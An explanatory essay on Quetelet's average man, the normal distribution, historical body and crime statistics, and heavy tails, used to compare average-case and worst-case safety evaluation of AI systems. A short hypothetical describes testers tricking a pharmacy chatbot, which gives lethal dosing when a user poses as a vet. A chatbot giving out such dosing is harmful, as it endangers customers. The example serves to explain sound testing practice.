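# Quetelet's Average Man and the Evaluation of AI Systems: Typical Behaviour, Population Norms and Rare Failures

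## The average man, the normal curve and two ways to judge an AI system

The average man (in French, *l'homme moyen*) is a fictitious person who has the mean value of every trait in a population, from height and weight to the inclination to commit crimes. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) developed the idea in the 1830s and 1840s. He held that real people vary around this average much as an astronomer's readings vary around the true position of a star, and that the variation follows a bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution. Some testers of AI systems also use averages, reporting how often a system fails or how it compares with a typical human. An accurate average can still give little information about a rare failure that does great harm, so other testers look for the worst the system can do.

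### From one star to many people

Quetelet grew up in Ghent, lost his father at seven and was teaching mathematics at seventeen. Hankins (1908), in *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician*, reports that he wrote poems and an opera libretto before Jean Guillaume Garnier, the professor of astronomy at Ghent, drew him towards science. In 1819 he moved to Brussels, where he persuaded the government to build an observatory. To prepare for it, he went to Paris in 1823 and met Laplace, Fourier and Poisson, three leading authorities on probability. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, credits them with inspiring the core of his later theory. His main book, *Sur l'homme*, came out in 1835, and an Edinburgh publisher issued it in English in 1842 as *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*. He also belonged to more than 100 learned societies and founded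 the International Statistical Congress. Most people who have heard of him know him through the body mass index, which Donnelly (2016), in *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science*, treats as marginal to his career.

Quetelet knew well that astronomers' readings of the same star never quite agree. The star has only one position, so the disagreement must be error. According to Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, a history of how statisticians have understood spread, astronomers looked for systematic errors, which have an identifiable cause (such as a badly divided scale or an observer's habit), and corrected for them. They treated the remaining disagreement as accidental, as likely to fall on one side of the truth as on the other, and took the mean so that the errors would largely cancel. In 1755 the mathematician Thomas Simpson calculated how much taking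 the mean helps. In one of his cases, a single reading had a 66.7% chance of landing within two units of the truth, and the mean of six readings had a 96.7% chance. In general, precision grows with the square root of the number of readings, so the mean of a hundred readings is ten times as precise as a single reading.

Thomas Bayes did not believe this. He thought that an imperfect instrument's error would remain in the result however often one used it. He was right about systematic error. If the scale is off by a millimetre, averaging a million readings will give a very precise answer with the same millimetre of error.

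Quetelet extended the method to people, and explained this step most clearly in the twentieth of his *Letters* on probability (1846), which Armatte follows stage by stage. He first imagined someone measuring the chest of a statue of a gladiator a thousand times. The readings would cluster around the true circumference and thin out on either side. If a living person replaced the statue, breathing would add to the error and widen the cluster. He then supposed that a thousand sculptors each copied the statue and someone measured every copy once, so that the readings combined the sculptors' errors with the measurer's. Quetelet said that this experiment had already been done with living copies. A medical journal in Edinburgh had printed the chest measurements of several thousand Scottish soldiers, and they clustered around their mean in the same way. He wrote that he would struggle to tell those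 figures from an equally long series of clumsy measurements of one man.

If the analogy holds, the mean of the soldiers is the model and the differences between them are errors in copying it. Quetelet accordingly attributed the type to "constant" causes and individual differences to "accidental" ones. He had been more careful in a memoir on human growth from the early 1830s, quoted by Hankins, which calls the average man "a fictitious being". By the time of the *Letters*, Quetelet was treating the average man as a biological type, and in *Du système social* (1848) he extended the scheme to moral and intellectual qualities.

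The economist Francis Edgeworth identified the weak point in 1885. He wrote that repeated observations are "different copies of one original", whereas measurements of different people are "different originals affording one generic portrait". A star has a position even if nobody averages the readings, but the average soldier is only the result of a calculation. Armatte also objects to the difference in scale. Quetelet supposed that half the readings of the statue would fall within 1 millimetre of the mean, but for the soldiers the corresponding distance was 33 millimetres. Better instruments have steadily reduced astronomers' errors, but they cannot reduce the differences between people, because those differences are real.

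### The normal distribution

Two numbers fix a normal distribution. The mean, μ, is the sum of the values divided by how many there are, and it marks the centre. The standard deviation, σ, measures spread: take each value's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the square root. The height of the curve at any value x is then

f(x) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

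Because the exponent contains the squared distance from the centre, the curve's height shrinks by a larger factor with each equal step into the tail, the region far from the centre where rare and extreme values lie.

| Distance from the mean | Share lying further out, both sides together | Share lying further out, one side only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6%, or 1 in 22 | 2.3%, or 1 in 44 |
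| 3 standard deviations | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 | 0.13%, or 1 in 740 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006%, or 1 in 1.7 million | 0.00003%, or 1 in 3.5 million |

In a normal distribution, the share of cases more than three standard deviations from the mean is about 1/17 of the share beyond two, and the share beyond five is about 1/4,700 of the share beyond three. Anyone who assumes a normal curve is therefore making a very strong claim about how rare the extremes are, usually based on data from the middle.

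Measurements often follow a normal curve because they can arise from many small, independent causes added together. Suppose that a hundred causes act on a measurement, and that each independently pushes it one millimetre up or down with equal chance. Only one of the roughly 10³⁰ possible arrangements gives a total of 100 millimetres, because every cause must push up. About 10²⁹ arrangements give a total of zero, which needs fifty pushes each way. Totals near the middle are common because so many arrangements produce them. The standard deviation is 10 millimetres, so a result 50 millimetres too high is five standard deviations above the mean. Reaching it requires at least 75 of the 100 causes to push up, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3.5 million, as in the table. The central limit theorem generalises the example. It states that a sum of many independent contributions, none large enough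 to dominate, is close to normally distributed almost regardless of how each contribution behaves.

Each of those conditions matters. If one shared cause affects many contributions at once, or if effects multiply instead of adding, the result may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve.

The astronomer John Herschel derived the curve differently. In *On the Theory of Probabilities*, his 1850 review of Quetelet's *Letters*, he considers a ball dropped at a mark on the floor. He assumes that the chance of a miss depends on its distance and not its direction, and that the sideways part of the miss is independent of the forward part. The probability must then be a function of the squared distance, and multiplying the function's values for the squares of the two parts must give its value for the sum of those squares. Only an exponential function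 has this property, and an exponential function of the squared distance gives the normal curve.

Herschel also pointed out that one can average anything, including the heights of the houses in a town, but the result describes a natural centre only if the values cluster around it in a regular way. That distinction is still useful, but Herschel also took the regular clustering of the soldiers' chest measurements as proof that nature had a model in view. The central limit theorem undercuts that inference, because the bell shape will appear without any model if ancestry, diet, work and many other things each add a little to a man's chest size.

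### The typical and the desirable

The word "norm" can mean what is typical of a group or a standard that the group ought to meet, and the two are easy to confuse. In a town where most adults have decayed teeth, decay is typical but still unhealthy. A population norm is a norm in the first sense, based on how a population actually performs or behaves, such as its mean or a percentile. It also depends on the reference population, the group of people chosen for measurement.

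Quetelet conflated the two ideas. If the average man were completely determined, he wrote in the *Treatise*, one might consider him "the type of perfection", and everything that differed from his proportions or condition would amount to "deformity and disease". One page later, he wrote that a person who combined all the average qualities of his time would represent "all which is grand, beautiful, and excellent". Medicine seems to have made this conflation easy. Quetelet argued that a doctor who finds a pulse too quick is comparing the patient with "an average man, or one in a normal state". With that "or", he turns a fact about frequency into a judgement about health. This works tolerably well for pulses, since a pulse far from the usual one is often a sign of illness, but being unusual is not what makes someone ill.

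The shortcut works much less well in politics. Quetelet thought the best system for a people was the one that suited its common ideas and needs. He considered the objection that most people might want something unjust, and replied that he did not think they could, but that if they did, a government would have to give it to them anyway to avoid a violent crisis. The first part of this reply assumes what it needs to prove, and the second is advice about avoiding revolutions, which has no bearing on whether the majority is right.

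Quetelet accepted that the average man changes from one century and one people to another. He warned that laws about masses are "essentially imperfect when applied to individuals", and recommended that people record their measurements while healthy so that a doctor could later use them for comparison. He could also evidently distinguish the typical from the desirable when he deplored what was typical. He found yearly crime totals remarkably steady but did not think this made crime acceptable, and he described prisons and scaffolds as a budget that society should strive to cut.

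Donnelly notes that critics at the time derided Quetelet's idea that departure from the average was monstrous. Herschel made a strong argument against a similar view held by the painter Joshua Reynolds, who, like Quetelet, taught that beauty lies close to the average form. Herschel observed in 1857 that if this were true, ugliness would be extremely rare and the highest beauty would be the most ordinary thing. The objection also applies to Quetelet, because values near the mean are the most common on his own curve.

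Evaluating AI systems requires the same care. Showing that a system performs as well as the average person places it within a population, but whether that is good enough depends on the job.

### Average-case and worst-case evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a system behaves harmfully or can be made to. Testers give the system inputs, such as questions or tasks that require software tools. They record what it does and score the results against a criterion they set beforehand, such as whether an answer contains usable instructions for making a poison. The results depend heavily on how the testers choose the inputs.

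In an average-case evaluation, testers measure an AI system's average behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs, such as a random sample of last month's conversations. In a worst-case evaluation, they search for the most harmful behaviour the system can produce, however rare, and choose inputs because they might break it.

An imaginary pharmacy has a chatbot that answers customers' questions. One team draws 10,000 real questions at random and finds two answers that recommend a dangerous dose, a failure rate of 0.02%. Another team spends a week trying to trick the chatbot and finds that it gives a lethal dose nine times out of ten when a user claims to be a vet and asks for a table. The pharmacy can use the random sample to estimate that 50,000 questions a month will produce about ten dangerous answers, and the second team's search to see what one malicious or unlucky customer could obtain.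 Both results are correct, but the pharmacy cannot work out either one from the other. The vet's request may not occur once in the 10,000 questions, and the search doesn't measure how often real customers phrase things that way.

Both methods can mislead. The average applies only to the distribution it was calculated from, and it can be badly wrong when the customers change or some of them turn hostile. The search has no natural end. If the team finds no failures, the chatbot may be safe or the team may not have looked hard enough. Any failure the team does find may depend on an input so contrived that no customer would ever type it.

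### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose people use a system n times, and each use fails independently with probability p. The expected number of failures is np. A single use succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the probability p of failure on each use is 1 in 10,000. In 100 uses, the expected number of failures is 0.01, and the chance of seeing any is about 1%. In 10,000 uses, the expected number is 1, and the chance of seeing at least one is 63%. In a million uses, the expected number is 100, and the chance of seeing none is negligible. A tester who tries the system 100 times will therefore almost certainly miss failures that a company using it heavily will almost certainly see.

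Only the formula for the chance of at least one failure requires the uses to be independent. If they are not, two systems with the same average number of failures can present very different risks. For example, a single fault that affects all million uses might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The expected number of failures is still 100, but the chance of any failure falls from near certainty to 0.01%, and all million uses fail together if the fault occurs.

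Testers usually face the reverse problem. They have seen no failures and want to know how large p could still be. They usually find the value of p at which n tests would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

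With 1,000 clean tests the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which means about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero or close to it, but 1,000 tests cannot rule out a rate that high. Lowering the bound to one failure per million by this method would take three million clean tests, which explains the appeal of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample instead of its average. Even with three million tests, the bound holds only if the tests were drawn from the same distribution as the later uses, so a clean run on ordinary customers' questions puts no limit on how often the pharmacy's chatbot will fail with people who are trying to break it.

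## Soldiers' chests and conscripts' heights: the data behind the average man

The averages in Quetelet's 1835 book could not show by themselves that a population has a type, because any set of measurements has an average. He also needed evidence that people vary around their average as astronomers' readings vary around the position of a star. *Tales of Statisticians*, an online series of short biographies, dates his first publication of such evidence to 1844. His best-known examples were the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers and the heights of 100,000 French conscripts.

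### The Scottish chests

As Hankins notes, Quetelet distinguished "means properly so called", which estimate something real, such as the girth of a statue, from "arithmetic means", which only summarise a collection, such as the houses in Herschel's example. Both are calculated the same way, so Quetelet used the shape of the distribution to tell them apart.

In the thought experiment about the statue, Quetelet inferred from the bell-shaped curve of the soldiers' chest measurements that their chests were all imperfect copies of a single model. That inference works only if nothing except copying a model produces such a curve. Anyone with the figures can check whether the measurements follow the curve at all.

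The figures came from an 1817 article in the *Edinburgh Medical and Surgical Journal*. According to the data page *Chest sizes of 5738 Scottish soldiers*, the article's title describes them as the sizes of men in different counties of Scotland, "taken from the local militia". In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton, an English scientist who took up Quetelet's curve in the 1860s, reprinted Quetelet's comparison of these measurements with the curve. He thought the agreement "must strike the most unpractised eye". He labelled the columns as men per 1,000, but they add up to 10,000.

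| Chest, inches | Observed per 10,000 | Calculated per 10,000 | Observed ÷ calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33–34 | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 141 | 110 | 1.28 |
| 37 | 732 | 732 | 1.00 |
| 39 | 1,867 | 1,838 | 1.02 |
| 40 | 1,882 | 1,987 | 0.95 |
| 41 | 1,628 | 1,675 | 0.97 |
| 43 | 645 | 560 | 1.15 |
| 44 | 160 | 221 | 0.72 |
| 45 | 87 | 69 | 1.26 |
| 46–48 | 47 | 20 | 2.35 |

Galton was right about the middle of the distribution. Chests from 36 to 42 inches account for 89% of the men, and at each of those sizes the observed figure is within about 5% of the calculated one. The curve fits the largest chests much less well. At 46 inches and over, there are 47 men per 10,000, while the curve gives 20. In the sample, that means 26 or 27 men instead of 11 or 12.

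Some of this gap comes from the way Quetelet fitted his curve. His calculated column has a standard deviation of almost exactly 2 inches, whereas the soldiers' measurements have a standard deviation of 2.05 inches. A normal curve with the soldiers' mean (39.8 inches) and standard deviation gives about 29 men per 10,000 at 46 inches and over, or 16 or 17 in the sample. That leaves an excess of about ten men, which may be real but is not far outside what chance could produce. There is no excess at the smallest sizes.

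Refitting the curve changes the tail far more than the middle. It lowers the expected number of 40-inch men by 3%, from 1,987 to about 1,920 per 10,000, but raises the expected number at 46 inches and over by more than 40%. Anyone who judges a curve by how well it fits the bulk of the data will hardly notice the error.

### Copying errors and eight tests

Quetelet's counts also contained transcription errors. The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler found them by comparing the counts with the 1817 article, and published corrections in 1986, according to *Chest measurements of Scottish Militiamen*, part of the documentation for the HistData collection of historical data sets. In *Was Quetelet's Average Man Normal?*, Gallagher (2020) ran eight tests of normality on both the original and corrected counts. Each test assumes that the data came from a normal distribution, then calculates how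 often chance alone would produce a departure from normality as large as the one in the sample. If that would happen very rarely, the tester rejects the assumption.

On Quetelet's original counts, six of the eight tests gave strong evidence against normality. On the corrected counts, the χ² (chi-squared) test no longer did, but the other five still did. Both versions were consistent with a normal curve on the remaining two tests, the D'Agostino–Pearson K² and Jarque–Bera. These two use only skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which depends heavily on the tails. Their results are a reason not to make too much of the extra men with very large chests.

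The χ² test squares the gap between the observed and expected numbers at each chest size, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. In Galton's table, 89% of the men are in the rows from 36 to 42 inches, but those rows contribute only about a ninth of the total. The rows for 43, 44 and 46 inches contain 8% of the men and contribute about two-thirds. There are too many men at 43 inches and too few at 44, which could easily happen if someone copied men into the wrong row. It makes sense that this was the test whose result changed after Stigler's corrections.

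Gallagher attributes most of the other rejections to rounding, because the journal reported every chest measurement in whole inches. Many tests of normality compare the running total in the data with that of a normal curve. In Quetelet's data, the running total jumps from 44% of the men below 40 inches to 63% at 40 inches or below, because 1,079 men are recorded at exactly 40 inches. A smooth normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has 53% of men below 40 inches. The running total is more than nine percentage points away from the curve on either side of the jump, and in a sample of this size a gap of two points is enough to reject normality. A perfectly normal population would fail in the same way if its chest measurements were rounded to whole inches.

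A larger sample also makes the same error in the curve easier to detect. At 43 inches, Quetelet's uncorrected table has 6.45% of the men and his curve gives 5.6%. In a sample of 100 men, this would be a difference of less than one man, too small to notice. Among 5,738 men it is a difference of 49, nearly three times the typical chance variation in that row. Among 100,000 men it would be 850, nearly twelve times the chance variation.

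*Against normality testing* (2023) argues that real quantities are almost never exactly normal, so a large enough sample will lead the test to reject normality. We therefore learn little from a rejection about whether the curve is good enough for a particular job. Suppose a quartermaster orders 100,000 jackets using Quetelet's calculated column. He will have enough for the men with 38-inch chests, but only about 200 for the roughly 470 men who measure 46 inches or more. The curve is good enough for supplying the first group but not the second.

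### The missing conscripts

With the French conscripts, Quetelet went further and used the curve to argue that the data were faulty. *Hereditary Genius* gives the figures, and I have not combined any rows at the short end.

| Height, inches | Measured | Calculated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 61.8 | 28,620 | 26,345 | +2,275 |
| 61.8 to 62.9 | 11,580 | 13,182 | −1,602 |
| 62.9 to 63.9 | 13,990 | 14,502 | −512 |
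| 63.9 to 65.0 | 14,410 | 13,982 | +428 |
| 65.0 to 66.1 | 11,410 | 11,803 | −393 |
| 66.1 to 69.3 | 17,500 | 17,439 | +61 |
| Above 69.3 | 2,490 | 2,645 | −155 |

The army rejected men in the lowest group as too short. That group has 2,275 more men than the curve gives, and the two groups just above it have 2,114 fewer. Quetelet concluded that somewhat over 2,000 men had escaped service through false measurements. A man slightly above the limit could get himself recorded as slightly below it by bending his knees or bribing an official. Galton called the inference bold, but agreed that someone seemed to have moved men improperly from the second-lowest group into the lowest.

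The position of the break supports Quetelet. *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (Stigler, 1996) reprints a table of minimum army heights in France and Saxony, which gives 157 cm (61.8 inches) for 1818. This is exactly where the surplus ends and the shortage begins. The size of the break also supports him. Among taller men, where nobody had an obvious reason to cheat, the curve is off by about 400 men in two of the height groups. That is more than chance would explain, so the curve did not describe honest heights exactly, but the surplus of short men is more than five times as large.

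The suspicion of fraud is still much better supported than the figure of 2,000. The table groups together everyone under 61.8 inches, so it doesn't separate men just under the limit, where cheating would put them, from men who were far shorter. Quetelet also estimated how many short men there should have been by assuming that heights are normally distributed. If poor food had stunted some conscripts, or some had not finished growing, there would be a real surplus of short men over that estimate.

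Missing men can also distort the figures. *Comment tenir compte des erreurs de mesure dans l'estimation de la stature*, a modern study of French conscription reports, finds that heights within individual departments often have an abnormal distribution. It links some of the strangest cases to the proportion of men in the class of 1906 who did not turn up for examination, and gives deliberate or accidental misreporting as another possible explanation. These records are from long after Quetelet's, but they make his suspicion of fraud more plausible. They also point to absence as a second possible cause, which his table could not separate from fraud.

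Quetelet treated the soldiers' agreement with the curve as evidence of a type, and the conscripts' disagreement as evidence of cheating. If every departure from the curve counts as a fault in the data, no data can count against the curve. Quetelet at least had grounds for suspecting the conscripts, who had a motive for cheating and a known height limit to get under. Others reasoned the same way without such grounds. Stigler describes an 1875 geology paper in which Tylor compared the outlines of hills with a normal curve and treated whatever was missing as erosion, and a Swedish statistician, Balchen, who in 1869 dismissed an average of trade figures as worthless because their course over the years did not look like a normal curve.

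The biographical page *Lambert Adolphe Jacques Quetelet* calls this habit of seeing normal distributions too readily in data with a single peak "Quetelismus". The word "normal" probably made the habit worse. Karl Pearson, a statistician who had promoted the name, wrote in 1920 that it led people to think other distributions "are in one sense or another 'abnormal'".

### One type or several

Even a perfect fit would not have shown that the French or the Scots had one type. The militia came from different counties, and the French conscripts came from regions that Galton thought had distinct populations, including Normandy, Brittany, Alsace, Provence and Auvergne. He was impressed that the conscripts' combined heights followed the curve anyway. But if a mixture of regional types produces the same curve as one national type, the curve is not evidence for either one over the other.

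Suppose two militias of equal size have normally distributed chest measurements, with means of 39 and 41 inches and a standard deviation of 2 inches in each. The combined mean is 40 inches, which is not the type of either militia. A single normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the combined group puts 17.7% of the men in the 40-inch row, while the mixture puts 17.5% there. Among 5,738 men, the difference is about 13, less than half the typical chance variation in that row. The combined curve for two equal groups like these has two peaks only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations, or 4 inches in this case.

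Real populations behave similarly. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* fits a normal curve to the heights of 8,585 men, nearly three-quarters of them born in England and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Ireland. The Scots were about two inches taller on average than the Welsh, but the pooled heights still have one peak. Yule warns that comparing a table with a fitted curve is only a "rough test" of normality, so the judgement of Galton's unpractised eye was not very reliable.

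The opposite inference, from two peaks to two types, can also be wrong. The French statistician Louis-Adolphe Bertillon found two peaks in the heights of conscripts from the Doubs, a department on the Swiss border, and explained them by the presence of two races. The Italian army doctor Ridolfo Livi later attributed the peaks to converting the measurements between inches and centimetres. For example, if officials record heights in whole inches and someone then sorts them into 3-centimetre groups, most groups will contain one whole-inch value but some will contain two, and those will look unusually full.

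Even without hidden subgroups, the curve does not prove that a model exists, because many small causes can produce it without one. The soldiers' mean was still useful for comparing them with other soldiers or estimating how much cloth a regiment would need.

### Galton and the study of differences

Galton accepted Quetelet's curve but was more interested in the people far from its centre. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes Quetelet as treating every deviation from the average as undesirable. Galton considered one end of the curve much better than the other, and later coined the word "eugenics" for breeding more people like those at the end he preferred.

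In *Hereditary Genius*, Galton argued that since Scottish chests and French heights followed the curve, British heights must follow it too, and so must every other physical feature, including the size of the brain. He then extended the argument to mental ability. He wanted to know how many exceptionally able people a nation should expect, but he had no measurements of ability comparable to the chest table, so he took the numbers from the curve. This was much riskier than Quetelet's use of the curve because Galton relied on the tail, where, in the chest data, a change of under 3% in the standard deviation can alter the estimate by 40%.

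Galton later found a method that did not need the curve. In *Natural Inheritance*, he lists measurements by "grade", the percentage of the group who fall below a given value. Among 811 men aged 23 to 51 whom his laboratory measured at an exhibition in 1884, the heights at grades 5, 50 and 95 were 63.2, 67.9 and 72.4 inches. The outer two are 4.7 and 4.5 inches from the middle one, so the heights are nearly symmetrical. The grades would also have shown a lopsided distribution, because the method only requires putting people in order.

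Grades also show where one person ranks, which a mean cannot do, but that rank depends on the reference population. A woman of 66.4 inches was taller than 90% of the 770 women in the same table but only about 30% of the men.

Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* quotes Galton's complaint that anthropologists would find wide fields of inquiry if they ceased "to narrow their view to the consideration of the Average". Galton also wanted candidates for some public services to receive marks for physical fitness, which would require examiners to rank individuals. But his grades ran only from 5 to 95. About 40 of the 811 men were taller than the value at grade 95, too few to show how tall the tallest man in 10,000 would be. To estimate that, he would have needed to measure many more men or assume a normal curve again.

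## Crime, income and war: social data that do not follow the normal curve

Quetelet could not measure honesty or courage directly, so he extended the average man from bodies to character by counting acts that officials record, such as crimes, suicides and marriages. He called the results moral statistics. Hankins notes that Quetelet suggested a normal curve for moral traits but never constructed one. Later researchers found that crimes, incomes and war deaths are distributed very differently from the soldiers' chest measurements, with a few people or events contributing a great deal to the total and most contributing little.

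### The budget of prisons and scaffolds

France was the best place to start because its justice ministry published yearly accounts of the criminal courts from 1825 on. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831, English translation 1984), Quetelet presented data from four years of trials before the assize courts, which handled serious crime. He left out 1825 because that year's records did not separate the accused by age or sex.

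| Year | Accused | Crimes against persons | Crimes against property | Convicted | Convicted per 100 accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 6,988 | 1,907 | 5,081 | 4,348 | 62.2 |
| 1827 | 6,929 | 1,911 | 5,018 | 4,236 | 61.1 |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 1,844 | 5,552 | 4,551 | 61.5 |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 1,791 | 5,582 | 4,475 | 60.7 |

The sentences looked just as regular. Each year the courts sent about 280 people to forced labour for life and about 1,050 to forced labour for a term. Quetelet compared prisons, hulks and scaffolds to a budget that France paid more regularly than its financial one. Death sentences, however, were the least regular of these punishments. Quetelet admitted in a footnote that they had fallen from year to year, perhaps because judges disliked passing them.

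Quetelet also forecast that in 1830 there would again be about one person accused for every 4,463 inhabitants, and that the courts would convict about 61 of every 100 accused. If the figures were very different, he would conclude that some cause had changed. France had a revolution that July, the courts closed for a time, and the number of accused fell slightly. Quetelet reasonably attributed the fall to these events, but this explanation kept it from counting against his forecast, much as the suspicion of fraud had kept the conscripts' heights from counting against the normal curve.

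Quetelet defined the propensity to crime as the probability that a person commits a crime, given similar circumstances. To see how it changed with age, he compared the number of people accused at each age with the population of that age. The propensity peaked at about 25 and then declined. He attributed this to strength and passion developing before reason. People aged 21 to 30 made up 35% of the accused in France in 1826–29 and 32% in England in 1834. But 12% of the English accused were under 16, against 2% of the French, partly because English assizes tried many minor offences that France sent to lower courts. The measured propensity of young people therefore depended partly on legal procedure.

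Court records also include only some crimes. Quetelet accepted that his figures would be worthless unless recorded crimes were a nearly fixed fraction of all crimes. He thought the fraction was close to one for murder, because people notice when somebody disappears, and much lower for theft, because many victims don't report it. He argued that the fraction would stay fixed as long as the police, victims and criminals behaved as before, and he took the steadiness of the recorded figures as confirmation. That steadiness is weak evidence, because if the courts could hear only so many cases a year, the number of trials would be steady even while the amount of crime rose and fell.

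### Steady totals and individual people

Quetelet put the odds of a French person being accused in a given year at 1 to 4,462. Suppose that all 32 million inhabitants had this same chance, independently of each other. The expected number of accused would be about 7,170, with a standard deviation of about 85. If instead 14,340 people each had an even chance of being accused, independently of each other, and everyone else had none, the expected number would still be 7,170, with a standard deviation of about 60. The two populations would be hard to tell apart from yearly totals alone, even though nobody in the second has the average chance of being accused.

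Quetelet partly understood this, since he thought it impossible to compare two men's propensities to crime by watching them, because both might commit no crime during that time. Some of his readers were less careful. According to Jahoda, the historian Henry Thomas Buckle used Quetelet's findings in 1857 to argue that a given state of society must produce a certain number of suicides, and that neither love of life nor fear of the next world could prevent them. The philosopher John Venn rejected this as fatalism. Venn was right, since a yearly total records what people did and cannot make anyone do it. As Hankins points out, the people counted in such a total come from one extreme of the population, and those at the other extreme are in no danger of being counted in it.

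Quetelet was more hopeful than Buckle. In a passage in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he wrote that society prepares the ground for crime and the criminal is its instrument, but he found this comforting because people can change their institutions. If a reform removes one of the causes, the total should fall. A steady total is therefore good evidence for judging such a reform, but we can infer very little from it about who would otherwise have offended.

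### Lexis's test of stability

Nobody had yet checked whether the totals were as steady as they looked. The encyclopedia entry *Lexis, Wilhelm* cites John Maynard Keynes's complaint that Quetelet and others asserted the stability of social statistics with little evidence. On Hankins's reading, Quetelet also seems to have attributed the remaining yearly fluctuations to free will. But chance alone would produce some fluctuation, just as a lottery's results differ from year to year.

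In the late 1870s the German economist Wilhelm Lexis compared the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of recorded yearly counts with the variance that chance alone would produce. If each of n people independently has the same probability p of being counted, that theoretical variance is np(1 − p). Hertz, in *Lexis, Wilhelm*, writes that Lexis called the ratio of the recorded variance to the theoretical one Q, in homage to Quetelet. Chance alone would produce a Q near 1. A Q well above 1 means that the probability changed from year to year, or that the cases were not independent, as when the police arrest a whole gang.

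The sex ratio at birth passed the test. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, a student of Lexis, described the work in a 1904 review, translated in Sheynin's *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz* (2019). Lexis calculated the ratio for each month over two years in 34 Prussian districts, which gave him 816 figures. They varied about as much as random draws from an urn containing 1,063 boys for every 1,000 girls would. Most population and moral statistics failed because they fluctuated more than chance allowed.

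In Quetelet's own table, the yearly number of accused has a standard deviation of 247, when chance alone would give about 85. The ratio of their squares, Q, is about 8.5, which is far too high to be chance even with only four years of data. Nearly all the excess comes from property crime, which has a Q of about 17 because it rose by a tenth between 1827 and 1828. Crimes against persons have a Q of about 1.75, which could be chance, and the conviction rate has a Q of about 1.3. Quetelet was therefore right that the conviction rate was steady, since it varied little more than chance would produce, but he was wrong about suicides, which he also thought alarmingly regular. The French recorded 1,542 suicides in 1827 and 2,084 in 1831, and the five yearly figures have a Q of about 22, though better reporting may account for some of the rise.

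A series can have a high Q and still be fairly stable. Beyond what chance explains, the number of accused varied by only about 3% a year. The test detected such a small variation because France had so many people. If the probability p varies between years with variance v, then Q is approximately 1 + nv/(p(1 − p)), which grows with the population n. In a district of 320,000 people, the same 3% variation would give a Q of about 1.08, too close to 1 for anyone to notice the variation. Bortkiewicz credits Lexis with this explanation of why series based on small numbers so often seem to vary by chance alone.

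### A few boys and half the offences

Lexis's test cannot measure how unevenly people offend within a single year, so researchers have to follow individuals to find out. Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin did so in *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), which covered all 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from their tenth birthday to their eighteenth. They counted every offence for which the police recorded a contact with one of the boys. The following table uses figures from *The 1945 and 1958 Birth Cohorts* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Tracy, 1982).

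| Recorded offences before 18 | Boys | Share of boys | Offences | Share of offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,470 | 65.1% | 0 | 0% |
| One | 1,613 | 16.2% | 1,613 | 15.8% |
| Two to four | 1,235 | 12.4% | 3,296 | 32.3% |
| Five or more | 627 | 6.3% | 5,305 | 51.9% |

The average boy committed 1.03 offences, but about two-thirds of the boys had no recorded offence, and the 627 "chronic" offenders averaged about eight and a half each. The chronic offenders committed 71% of the cohort's murders and 82% of its robberies.

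Some concentration would occur by chance even if every boy had the same propensity to offend. If offences had fallen on the boys independently and with equal probability, about 3,560 boys would have had none and about 40 would have had five or more. The 6.3% with the most offences would have had about 21% of the total, which is still far below the actual 51.9%. The chance of another offence also rose with the number a boy already had. About 35% of the boys had at least one offence, 53% of those had a second, and after the third the chance of another was over 70%.

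These are police records, so they partly reflect where the police looked. Half of the nonwhite boys had a record, compared with 29% of the white boys, and we cannot use these figures to separate differences in behaviour from differences in policing. Boys the police already knew may also have been easier to catch again. But offences were similarly concentrated in the next cohort. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1990), in *Prevalence of Delinquency*, followed 13,160 boys born in 1958, of whom 7.5% were chronic offenders. In the preliminary 1982 analysis, these boys accounted for 61% of the cohort's offences.

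Crime is similarly concentrated in other places. Across 15 datasets that include people who never offended, the most active 5% of the population account for about half of all crime, the most active 10% for about 66%, and the most active 20% for about 80%. Across 27 datasets on offenders only, the most active 10% account for about 41% and the most active 20% for about 58%. The rule that 20% of people commit 80% of crimes fits whole populations much better than offenders alone, although criminologists sometimes state it about offenders. The shares differ because including people with no offences makes the same crimes look more concentrated.

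The average of 1.03 offences per boy describes almost no boy well, but it is still reliable. There is a limit to how many offences one boy can commit before he turns 18, so adding or removing one boy would hardly change the average. With incomes or war deaths, one case can change the average a great deal.

### The Pareto distribution

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found a simple rule for high incomes in the 1890s. In the distribution that bears his name, the share of cases larger than x is

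P(X > x) = (m / x)^a, for x at or above m,

where m is the smallest possible value and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1.5, multiplying x by ten always divides the share of larger cases by about 32, however far into the tail x already is. On a normal curve, that factor would keep growing. A lower a means a heavier tail.

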